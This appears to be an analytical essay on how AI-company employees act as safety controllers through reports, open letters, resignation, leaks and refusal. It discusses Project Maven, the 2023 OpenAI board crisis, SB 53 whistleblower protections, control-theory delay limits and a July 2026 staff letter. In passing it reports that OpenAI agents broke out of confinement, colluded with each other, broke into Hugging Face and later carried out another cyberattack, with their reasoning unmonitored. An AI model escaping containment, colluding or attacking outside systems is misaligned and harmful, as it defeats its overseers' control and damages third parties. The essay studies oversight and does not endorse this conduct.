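An employee's warning can fail because of three different faults, and each needs a different remedy.

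Employees may lack information relevant to a decision because the company never collected it. Koch writes that OpenAI failed to monitor the reasoning of the agents that broke into Hugging Face, even after it had caught agents breaking out of their confinement to collude. If so, an employee could not have found out what the agents were planning, however open the company was with its staff. Better whistleblower protection would not have helped. The company needed to collect the information and give it to someone who could act on it.

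Alternatively, an employee may know a fact but misinterpret it. DeepMind staff can read their own contracts, but they cannot learn from the text how Google would use the clause. If, as Google says, it does not apply the clause to former employees, then someone who expects a lawsuit after leaving has misinterpreted the contract. One employee responded that even an unenforceable clause serves to intimidate people.

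Expert advice can correct an employee's misreading. AIWI recommends that insiders consult an independent lawyer before they escalate a serious concern. It also runs Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts technical questions without revealing confidential information. This is useful for someone who has an alarming test result and does not know whether it is unusual, although an expert who cannot see the confidential details may also misread it.

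The employee may also be right but unable to show it. Before May 2024, a former OpenAI employee could have correctly claimed that the company was buying lifelong silence, but anyone who had signed the agreement would have broken it by confirming that it existed. The claim became much easier to believe once a journalist had seen the document.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI (2025)*, a paper on how countries could check each other's compliance with AI rules, suggests that the parties to an agreement could decide in advance what a whistleblower may disclose. This could include a general description of a possible violation and enough information to investigate it, but not copies of models, data or code. An inspector could then look for the evidence, so the employee would not have to steal it or make a claim without it. The paper also notes that whistleblowers need enough information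 to recognise a violation, which such an agreement does not provide.

### What boards, regulators and the public know

Directors, regulators and members of the public also act on process models, and much of their feedback comes from the company they are trying to oversee. Bommasani and colleagues write that frontier AI developers have the fullest information about their models' capabilities and risks. Developers share most of this information deliberately, whether by choice, to follow an industry standard or to obey a rule. On a 2024 transparency index that Bommasani and colleagues cite, major developers scored an average of 31% for disclosing how they reduce risks and 15% for disclosing their models' effects once in use.

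Two older industries show what can go wrong. Tobacco companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful, but publicly emphasised doubt. Energy companies modelled global warming accurately from the 1960s to the 1980s while telling the public that the science was uncertain. In both cases regulators and the public had the wrong process model because the companies controlled much of the feedback.

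Employees can correct outsiders' beliefs. In 2024, Warren and Trahan, two members of the US Congress, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and cited both the company's exit terms and an open letter from current and former staff. They also repeated an accusation, connected with the board's attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, that he had withheld information. The lawmakers learned about the exit terms because former employees showed them to a journalist or spoke about them.

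However, outsiders do not always depend on insiders for information. Koch writes that Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI did, and that external investigators found at least one other incident that OpenAI had kept quiet for weeks. An attack on somebody else's servers leaves evidence outside the company, but a safety test that managers cut short does not, so regulators may hear about it only from management or an employee. Bommasani and colleagues add that developers do not fully understand their own technology, so no insider can report some of its risks. They therefore recommend both independent testing and protection for whistleblowers.

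The law may also give outsiders a narrow view of what counts as a problem. Bommasani and colleagues note that many whistleblower protections apply only to violations of the law. A developer that releases a model without following its own safety policy may clearly create a risk without breaking any law. They suggest that policymakers consider protecting good-faith reports about a wider range of risks. They set aside how these protections would interact with non-disclosure agreements, though they call the question essential.

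Katyal (2019) argues in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a *UCLA Law Review* article, that intellectual property law helps companies keep their algorithms from scrutiny, and that whistleblower protection can partly make up for this. One of her examples is Christopher Wylie, who risked liability for breaking his non-disclosure agreements when he revealed how Cambridge Analytica had harvested millions of Facebook profiles. Federal inquiries followed. Her argument is strongest where the people affected cannot observe the harm themselves, as when a job seeker cannot know which advertisements Facebook did not show them.

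A lack of public disclosures is harder to interpret than a disclosure. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) found no publicly known whistleblower or retaliation incidents at OpenAI since that summer. Staff may have had nothing to report, or may have feared the consequences of reporting. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

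Disclosures can also mislead. An employee who publishes one failed test may not know that a later version of the model passed it, and readers may assume the result describes the product on sale. Outsiders may also be unable to judge a sincere account. After the dismissals in autumn 2026, the three researchers said they believed they had stayed within the mandates of their jobs, and OpenAI said they had broken its rules. Nobody outside the company can settle that without seeing what the researchers shared and which rules applied.

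## The means by which employees act: reports, letters, exit, leaks and refusal

An employee who knows that a planned release is dangerous still needs an actuator, a way to change the plan. Staff without formal authority have six actuators: a report inside the company, a report to a regulator, an open letter, a resignation or the threat of one, a leak, and a refusal to do the work. Company rules give a board's veto its force, but these six depend on other sources of force, such as scarce skills, the law or press attention.

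### Exit and voice

In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished *exit*, which means leaving an organisation that is going wrong, from *voice*, which means staying and trying to change it. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, uses the distinction to explain how AI researchers and engineers had influenced their employers in the years up to 2019. Reports and letters are voice, and resignation is exit. A threat to resign is voice, but its force comes from the possibility of exit. Refusing a task is exit from that task but not from the job.

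Belfield traces the researchers' successes partly to bargaining power, meaning the ability to harm the other side if talks fail and to avoid or withstand harm oneself. Most conditions favoured AI staff. Companies relied on highly skilled people who were hard to replace, and specialists with little industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock. Online products need constant maintenance, so management could not wait out a dispute. Companies that sell to the public also had to worry about bad publicity, which makes Google easier to pressure than Palantir, a data analysis company that depends on a few large clients. However, few technology workers belonged to unions, and non-disclosure agreements limited what they could say.

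Belfield also describes AI researchers as an *epistemic community*, a network of experts who share beliefs about their subject and whom decision-makers listen to because of what they know. Such experts persuade most easily while an issue is new and uncertain. Their expertise lets staff influence decisions without threatening to resign, which works only if the reader is afraid of losing that expertise. A report about a failed test works if the reader trusts it.

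### The six actuators

| Means | Whom it reaches first | What gives it force | What it costs the user | Can the user repeat or withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal report | A manager, a compliance team or the board | The evidence and the reader's willingness to act | Often little, but sometimes a manager's trust or the job | Easy to repeat, correct or withdraw |
| Report to a regulator | A public authority | The authority's legal powers | Time, legal advice, risk of retaliation | The user can add to it but can hardly take it back |
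| Open letter | Management, colleagues, press and customers at once | The number and standing of the signers, press attention | Shared among signers, heaviest for the first | Repeatable, but the text stays public |
| Resignation | The manager, then colleagues | How hard the person is to replace | Salary, equity, access to information | Once only, though a threat can come and go |
| Leak | The press and the public | Evidence that the company did not choose to release | Dismissal, possibly a lawsuit | Irreversible |
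| Refusal | The manager who assigned the work | How few others can do the task | Discipline or dismissal | The user can end it the same day and do it again |

An internal report depends on the person who receives it more than the other means do. It can fail without anyone noticing, including its author, who may never get a reply. It is also riskier than it looks. The safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026 had raised concerns about child safety and objected to a launch. OpenAI denies that her dismissal was linked to either, but colleagues who saw her leave within weeks may consider the next report riskier.

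When a company is unwilling to respond to an employee's report, the employee can take it to a regulator, which may be able to compel the company to act. The report fails if the conduct is lawful, if the regulator has no power over it, or if nobody there understands the technology well enough to investigate.

Managers can ignore an internal memo, but when employees publish an open letter, managers have to consider journalists, customers and the colleagues who signed. Staff can also publish further letters, as employees did in July 2026 after the Right to Warn letter of June 2024. Management can judge a demand's support from the number of signatures, which can work against the organisers if, for example, four thousand people sign one year and a few hundred sign the next time.

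An employee can resign from a company only once, so someone who resigns over a minor issue cannot do so again over a serious one. Resignation also removes an observer inside the company from the control loop. The person who leaves loses access to test results and meetings, so their process model starts to go out of date that day. The people most worried about safety may also be the most likely to leave, which would leave fewer signers for the next letter. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, told an interviewer in 2019 that the best thing AI researchers could do was "vote with their feet", because there were too few of them to go around. That is good advice for choosing an employer, but an employee who resigns can no longer help control the employer's later decisions from inside.

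Threatening to resign avoids both problems as long as nobody has to carry out the threat, because the staff stay, keep watching, and can make the threat again. If the company refuses and nobody resigns, the next threat is likely to count for less.

Of these means, only a leak can give outsiders the company's own documents. The employee cannot correct it or take it back, and it may force a response before anyone has checked what the documents mean. It can also make the company more secretive, so that other employees know less afterwards. A refusal acts on the process directly, because the work stops whether or not the manager agrees with the reasons, but it fails when someone else will do the work.

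Belfield describes two collective refusals from 2018. In April, 50 researchers announced a boycott of all collaboration with the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology because they believed one of its centres was developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. The university soon clarified that it would not work on such weapons. The signers risked little, since they did not work there. In November, 20,000 Google employees and contractors stopped work for a day to protest against the company's handling of sexual harassment. The protest contributed to Google ending forced arbitration for its full-time staff. Both groups made specific demands, so participants could tell when the demands had been met.

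### Project Maven, 2018

In September 2017 Google signed an 18-month contract that let the US Defense Department use its AI tools to analyse drone footage for Project Maven. Many employees had no say in the contract, and the public did not know about it until the technology news site Gizmodo revealed it in March 2018. According to Fortune (2018), employees then used an internal petition to ask Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and to adopt and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. The New York Times reported in April that more than 3,000 employees had signed.

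About a dozen employees resigned in May. On Friday 1 June, Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told her staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019. Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reports that the number of signatures had passed 4,000 by then. That afternoon the organisers sent the signers a celebratory email, quoted in Bloomberg's *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018), which added that Google "will not pursue similar DoD contracts". Gizmodo published Greene's decision the same day, so information was leaking from the company at the end of the dispute as well as at the start.

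The information that reached Gizmodo corrected the process models of colleagues who did not know what their company was building. The petition showed how many employees objected and what they wanted. Although a company of Google's size could easily have replaced a dozen people, the resignations made the petition more credible, because letters from thousands of people are easier to ignore if nobody ever leaves.

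There is fairly strong evidence that the protest caused Google's decision not to renew its Pentagon contract. *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* (Wakabayashi and Shane, 2018) reports that Google hoped to head off a rebellion among its staff. However, employees had petitioned Google to cancel the contract, and the company completed it. Letting a contract lapse is a smaller concession than breaking it.

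The petition's demand for a policy had a longer effect. In June 2018 Google published AI principles in which it pledged not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. This turned the employees' temporary pressure into a company rule that managers were supposed to follow after the pressure faded. But employees did not control the rule, and Google removed the pledge when it updated the principles in February 2025.

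### Military contracts in 2026

Google employees tried again in spring 2026, when the company agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that close to 600 employees signed an open letter when news of the likely deal leaked, and that a Google DeepMind researcher said the number later reached about 1,000. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the military, and as of early May it had kept the deal.

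Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the agreement, but other employees still did not know about it after Google had signed. The DeepMind researcher said that Google had never clearly told employees it was negotiating the contract, and that some had not heard of the protest letter either. This would have limited how many people could sign the letter.

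Laura Nolan, a former Google employee who resigned over Project Maven, gives two further reasons why the staff had less influence than in 2018. Layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened their position, and managers hoped that AI might replace some engineers. Although the 2018 protest won its demand, she says Google responded by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to organise.

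Siding with employees had also become riskier for Google. In 2018, it could drop the contract and lose one customer's project. By 2026, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms. Anthropic had refused, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products within six months. Google's managers could therefore see what they might lose by siding with their employees, and employees' bargaining power depends on that potential loss as much as on their threat.

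The episode also counts against Belfield's suggestion, made in an appendix, that employees are *veto players*, actors whose agreement is necessary before the status quo can change. On this view, widespread military AI work would need the consent of the government, company management and the employees. In 2026 the government and Google's management agreed, and the objectors could not stop them. Belfield did make the idea depend on whether AI staff stayed cohesive. The objectors gathered a quarter as many signatures as in 2018, which suggests that Google's staff had not stayed cohesive, or that many were now afraid to sign.

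A similar Pentagon contract at OpenAI had a different outcome. Employees objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT, and at least one senior employee resigned. The chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for the "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to contain some guarantee against certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance, which Google's lacked. He added that OpenAI had published only part of its contract, so other clauses may undermine the guarantee. It is hard to say how much the employees contributed to the concession, because customers were leaving at the same time.

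### OpenAI, November 2023

The most powerful use of the threat to resign was against a board of directors. On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. In its announcement, quoted in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), the board said that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, which hindered it in its responsibilities, but did not explain what he had been less than candid about.

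*The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* reports that OpenAI's management team learned of the dismissal from the public announcement. According to Greg Brockman, the company's president, Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was the only manager who knew beforehand. The board made her interim chief executive. Brockman resigned that day, as did three senior researchers and dozens of other staff. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch.

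On Monday 20 November, Microsoft, which owned 49% of OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary, announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI laboratory. The same day, OpenAI's staff published a letter demanding that the directors resign, appoint two new independent directors and reinstate both men. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* reports that the signers wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft. Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for everyone.

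Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* reports about 500 signatures at first and more than 700 by Monday afternoon. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Fan and Nguyen give a lower count, nearly 670 out of 700. Both final counts are above 90%, though the Associated Press could not confirm that every signature came from an employee.

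The directors held out for another day. Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return, and he and Brockman were back in their jobs on Wednesday. The staff did not get everything they had asked for. Adam D'Angelo, who was on the board when it dismissed Altman, stayed on. Of the two board candidates the letter had proposed, Bret Taylor became chair, but Will Hurd did not join the initial board. Neither Altman nor Brockman got a seat on it.

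The staff met Ashby's action condition about as well as employees ever have, but they met the model condition badly. They knew what their labour was worth and that Microsoft would take them, but not what, if anything, the board had found about Altman's conduct. They therefore could not judge whether the board had good reason to dismiss him. They could see that it had handled the dismissal chaotically, and their letter concentrated on that.

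The employees were also putting pressure on the board, which had the formal authority to hire and fire the chief executive. OpenAI had justified having a non-profit board control a company partly by concerns about AI safety. The letter rejected the argument that OpenAI was moving too fast to consider safety. An analyst who models employees as a safety controller therefore has to allow for cases in which they disable another. Whether the pressure made OpenAI safer depends on whether the board was right to dismiss Altman, and most of the signatories had no way to tell.

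Some of the signers had formal authority themselves, including Murati and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. As a board member, Sutskever had helped make the decision to dismiss Altman and had arranged the call in which Altman learned of it. Within three days, he protested against the decision as an employee.

The threat was strong because of the staff's skills, but also because of Microsoft's offer and pressure from investors. The offer meant that signers had much less to lose by leaving, since they could expect to do similar work for the same managers the following week. Few employees who object to a release will have an offer like that. Fan and Nguyen mention reports from Saturday, two days before the letter, that pressure from investors and employees had already made the board want Altman back.

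The effect of exit also depends on the board's goals, because it only puts pressure on people who want to keep what the leavers would take with them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reports that, according to the letter, the directors had told executives that letting OpenAI be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. If they had acted on that belief, 747 resignations would not have changed their minds.

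### What the law protects

Most employees cannot count on a rival's job offer, so the risk of speaking up depends partly on whether the law protects them. California's SB 53, an AI-specific law enacted on 29 September 2025, applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), such a developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" who makes a protected report, or use a contract to prevent one. The employee may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, their own manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

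The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a "catastrophic risk", or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules. These rules require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a large developer that ignores its own framework is now breaking the law.

SB 53 also repairs part of the feedback loop inside the company. Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous channel, send each reporter a monthly update on the investigation, and share the reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter, withholding each report from any officer or director accused in it. If an employee shows in court that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This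 rule addresses the common dispute in which the company gives one reason for a dismissal and the employee suspects another.

The protection has large gaps, though, many of which Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* sets out:

- A covered employee is someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A court could read this as most of a company's security staff or as a few members of its safety team. Other employees have protection under California's general whistleblower law, but only when they report violations of law.
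- Contractors have no protection, although AI companies often use them to look for weaknesses in models. A California Legislature analysis lists the removal of contractors among the changes to the bill.
- A catastrophic risk must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control.
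- The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, while other breaches of SB 53 can cost up to $1 million. A lawsuit by the employee may be a stronger deterrent.

An employee who thinks a model is dangerous therefore has to estimate the size of a disaster that has not happened. The OpenAI executive's child-safety concerns would not meet SB 53's definition, however well founded. Most objections to military use would not meet it either, because SB 53 excludes risks from lawful federal activity and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. It is even less likely to cover DeepMind's staff in London, since it applies only to employment under California law.

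SB 53 also covers only some of the six means. It protects reports to managers and authorities but not disclosures to the press or the public, so a covered employee who signs an open letter or leaks a document gets no protection from it. The new provisions do not mention refusal to work, so an employee who refuses a task would have to look for protection elsewhere.

Even a protected report may reach someone who cannot act. The Institute for Law & AI points out that California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make those companies change their behaviour. The Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless somebody has broken the law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. On a control diagram, such a report improves the process model of a body that has no control arrow to the company.

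The European Union allows a wider range of people to report. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the whistleblower provisions in the EU's AI Act build on the EU's general Whistleblower Directive, and the Act creates a right to complain to a market surveillance authority, a public body that checks whether products follow the rules. The directive also protects family members, which SB 53 does not. That matters in places like the San Francisco Bay Area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI. The right to complain covers only infringements of the Act, so it does not help someone who believes that a model is dangerous but lawful.

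The United States has no federal whistleblower law for AI staff. Sayidali and colleagues describe three proposals. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, without SB 53's thresholds for deaths and damage. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act also has whistleblower provisions.

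Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the difference with the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face. Suppose an employee had foreseen the danger and warned a government body. It is unclear whether existing law would have protected the employee, because most state laws, apart from New York's, cover only reports of legal violations. The Grassley proposal would cover the warning if the employee reasonably believed the danger was substantial and specific.

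The defence bill gave these protections their best chance of a vote, but Congress had not passed it by mid-November, when Tiahrt (2026) argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* against adding AI chip export rules to it. In September, McDaniel (2026) found in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI, but expected that regulation might take time. Federal action could also weaken existing protection. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Whether employees in California would lose any protection depends on the final text's provisions on whistleblowers.

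### Famous successes and missing cases

Nobody has counted how often these means work. Project Maven and the OpenAI letter are well known because they were large, public and successful, so they are a poor guide to what an ordinary petition or resignation achieves. Belfield chose examples to illustrate the subject, not to measure a success rate. The list does include letters from 2018 that Belfield does not count as clear successes, in which staff at Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce objected to their companies' work with US immigration and border agencies.

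Belfield cites a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they felt might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. This suggests that AI staff are unusually willing to leave over such concerns, but it does not show that any of those companies changed a product after they left.

The missing cases bias the public record in different directions. Internal reports leave few traces whether they succeed or fail. If a manager reads a worrying report and quietly delays a release, it makes no headline, and the company has little reason to mention it. Internal reports may therefore work more often than the record suggests. Open letters and resignations probably work less often than it suggests, because the more public the means, the more likely people are to remember only its successes.

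Staff could probably achieve less against a technical hazard than the Maven and OpenAI successes suggest, since neither case involved stopping a dangerous model. The Maven staff objected to a customer and a use, and the OpenAI staff objected to the removal of a chief executive. In each case, hundreds or thousands of people could understand the demand without secret information, and anyone could see whether the company had met it. A safety objection to a release is usually harder to organise around. It may rest on a test result that a dozen people have seen and that confidentiality rules prevent them from sharing, and the company can answer it with a new safeguard that the objectors cannot check.

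Relying on repeated protest is a weakness. In August 2018, a few months after the Maven decision, Google employees learned of Project Dragonfly, a secret plan for a censored search engine for China, and had to start another protest letter. Two of the organisers wrote to colleagues that objecting to each new project was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". Each campaign also takes employees' time from their other work.

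Better evidence may come from California, where from 1 January 2027 the Attorney General must publish an annual summary, without names, of the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. This will be the first regular count of one of the six means. It will leave out reports that stay inside companies, and it will not show whether reporting changes anything unless it records what happened after each report.

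## How long employee action takes to have an effect

An employee's warning can be correct and persuade the decision-maker but still come too late. The *loop delay* is the time between a dangerous change in the process and the controller's response taking effect. The *hazard window* is the time within which the response must take effect to prevent the loss. Suppose a model gains a dangerous ability on 1 June and the company plans to release it on 30 June. The hazard window is 29 days, so a protest that changes the company's decision on 10 July can at most limit the damage.

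### Five parts of the delay

For an employee without formal authority, the loop delay has five parts:

- *Noticing* lasts from the dangerous change until an employee sees a sign of it.
- *Becoming convinced* lasts until the employee believes that the sign is real and serious enough to act on.
- *Coordinating or taking advice* covers finding colleagues who will sign, or consulting a lawyer or an outside expert.
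- *Transmitting* is the time the message takes to reach someone who can change the decision.
- *The recipient's response* covers reading, checking, deciding and carrying out the decision.

Each part starts when the previous one ends, so the parts add up. The action can prevent the loss only if

noticing + becoming convinced + coordinating + transmitting + response < hazard window

In the June example, suppose that employees take 12 days to notice the dangerous change, 5 to become convinced, 7 to coordinate and 1 to send their message, and that the response takes 14. The total is 39 days, ten more than the window allows. Sending the message faster would save at most a day. If the company had shown staff its test results a day after the change, they would have noticed in 1 day, and the total of 28 days would just have fitted the window.

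Saving time on one part of the process can lengthen another. A week spent with a lawyer may be worthwhile if it makes the report clear enough for a compliance team to check quickly. Employees have the least influence over how long the response takes, and often cannot estimate it in advance. OpenAI, for example, sets no deadline for answering safety concerns.

Employees can also lose the chance to act before anyone inside the company notices the danger. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing. Unless someone at OpenAI knew earlier and kept quiet, no letter or resignation could have come in time.

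### Time lags in social control structures

Leveson treats delay as a normal part of control. Every control loop has a lag between measuring the process and receiving the measurement, and another between giving a command and seeing the process change. Engineers designing aircraft collision-avoidance systems have to allow for the time a pilot takes to react and the aircraft takes to change course. Lags in social structures can be much longer. Safety standards, for example, can take years to write or revise, which may keep them behind current technology.

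Different parts of a structure may also change at different speeds. In 1994, American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. The fighters used new jam-resistant radios that could not communicate with the helicopters' older ones. Leveson uses the term *asynchronous evolution* when one part of a system changes without the necessary changes in the others. An AI developer would have the same problem if it gave its product teams a much more capable model while the safeguards still matched the previous one.

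According to Leveson, organisations commonly deal with such lags by delegating responsibility to lower levels, which get information sooner. When technology is changing quickly, the lower levels may also have to add to or adapt the controls passed down from above.

Staff close to the work can notice problems early, since an engineer who runs a safety test sees the result before any manager does. But Leveson's argument is about transferring responsibility, which in her scheme has to come with authority. If a company lets the engineer halt a launch, the engineer doesn't need to pass the information on or coordinate with others, and most of the wait for a response disappears. An engineer without that authority only notices the problem sooner, and may lose the time saved while looking for allies and persuading a manager. Leveson's argument therefore supports giving nearby staff the power to stop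 a launch, but it is a much weaker reason to rely on their protests.

Employees also have to choose between quick and accurate information. Leveson gives the example of a water utility, which can measure leftover chlorine for a quick indication of contamination or analyse water samples, which is slower but more accurate. Similarly, an employee can act early on a colleague's remark about a bad test result and risk being wrong, or wait for the full report and risk acting too late.

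When feedback arrives too late, a controller may have to act on a prediction instead, which engineers call *feedforward control*. Employees could similarly agree in advance which test result would make them refuse to work on a launch, so that they have finished coordinating by the time the result arrives.

### How much delay a growing hazard allows

A simple equation from control theory gives a sense of how much delay matters. Let x(t) be the size of a hazard at time t, meaning how far the process has strayed from its safe state. The hazard grows at rate a, which is greater than zero. A controller pushes back with strength k, but it reacts to the hazard as it was some time τ ago:

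x′(t) = a·x(t) − k·x(t − τ)

Here x′(t) is the rate at which the hazard changes. With no delay, the equation becomes x′ = (a − k)·x, and any k greater than a makes the hazard shrink. With a delay, k must still be greater than a, but if k is too large, the controller keeps pushing after the hazard has gone, overshoots the safe state, and corrects the overshoot too late, so the swings get bigger.

For a given k, the swings die out only if τ is shorter than arccos(a/k) / √(k² − a²). This limit rises towards 1/a as k falls towards a, so some value of k can stabilise the process only when aτ is below 1. *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* (2025) uses the same equation as an example and proves that the system is unstable at any feedback strength once the delay reaches 1/a.

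If a hazard doubles every four months, a is ln 2 / 4, or about 0.173 per month, and the delay must be shorter than about 5.8 months. A controller that can tolerate a delay close to this limit barely outpaces the hazard and would reduce it very slowly. If k is twice a, the limit falls to about 3.5 months. The longest possible delay is always about 1.44 times the doubling time, so for a hazard that doubles every month it is only about six weeks.

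Many organisations act at intervals, for example at quarterly board meetings. *Stability borders of feedback control of delayed measured systems* finds a similar limit for control at intervals. A controller acting on a reading one step old can stabilise a process only if an uncorrected disturbance would grow by a factor of less than two at each step. Directors who adjust policy every quarter using the previous quarter's figures could not contain a risk that doubles every quarter.

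The equation describes a controller that reacts continuously and in proportion to the hazard, so it does not predict what a letter or a resignation will achieve. A resignation happens once, and the number of signatures on a letter does not fall as the danger falls. A single act can do better than the limit suggests. If a letter persuades a company to cancel a launch, the hazard from that launch may stop growing altogether, and all that matters is whether the letter arrived within the window. A single act can also do worse, since a letter that everyone ignores has no effect however early it arrives.

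The four-month doubling time is also an assumption, and AI hazards may jump with each new model instead of growing smoothly. The equation still gives a reason to doubt that a more forceful protest can make up for a late one, because reacting more strongly to old information reduces the delay that the controller can tolerate. A controller that can forecast the hazard is not bound by this limit, which is one reason to prepare before the evidence is complete.

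### The July 2026 letter

In July 2026, AI employees organised a large protest within days of a serious incident, but its effect on policy is much harder to see. On 28 July, about a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of several AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing such development, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

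Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported that the letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list that day. It has 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, and 267 of all the signatories are anonymous. The total had reached 1,324 when Willison wrote about the letter a few days later.

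These are large numbers but small shares of the workforce. A tally in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* puts the signatories at about 4% of staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, based on employee numbers from LinkedIn. In November 2023, 97% of OpenAI's staff signed the letter against the board.

Most of the signatures were in place on the day of publication, so the organisers must have started collecting them earlier, but the letter gives no starting date. They may have been at work before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, since Nolan reports that Anthropic had already argued in June that the world lacked the tools to pace AI development. The week between the disclosure and the letter therefore does not measure how long it took to mobilise the signatories.

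Stan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter on the day it appeared. According to ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN report, OpenAI agreed that development might need pacing and said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Meta declined to comment, and Google had not responded by the time of the report.

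Anthropic's quick reply is unsurprising, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the letter. Endorsing it was also easy for the companies, because the signatories had asked the government to act and neither company committed itself to delaying a model. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that slowing down alone would put any company at a disadvantage. Amodei has formal authority over Anthropic's releases, but he has no more authority over US policy than a junior engineer who signed the letter.

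The response that the signatories wanted has been much slower. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the floor of the House of Representatives. On 9 October, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) predicted that none of the new Democratic proposals would pass that year. By 4 December, 129 days after the letter, three major frontier AI bills were under consideration and none was law, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

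One of the three, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would let the government set bounds on how quickly AI capabilities grow. The signatories had asked for something similar, but this does not show that the letter caused the proposal. Congress was already working on frontier AI before the letter. On 4 June, Roll Call reported a draft bill by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, and by 27 July, the day before the letter, Restrepo (2026) was describing a numbered bill, H.R. 9925, in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*.

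Other events between July and December may also have influenced lawmakers. *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a September essay by Amodei that called for pacing, and news of another cyberattack by OpenAI agents. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei the same day. A few days later, a coalition of advocacy groups urged the Senate to act, citing the summer's incidents and several whistleblower accounts in a letter that ARI (2026) published. The employees' letter may have made such demands more respectable, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the incidents.

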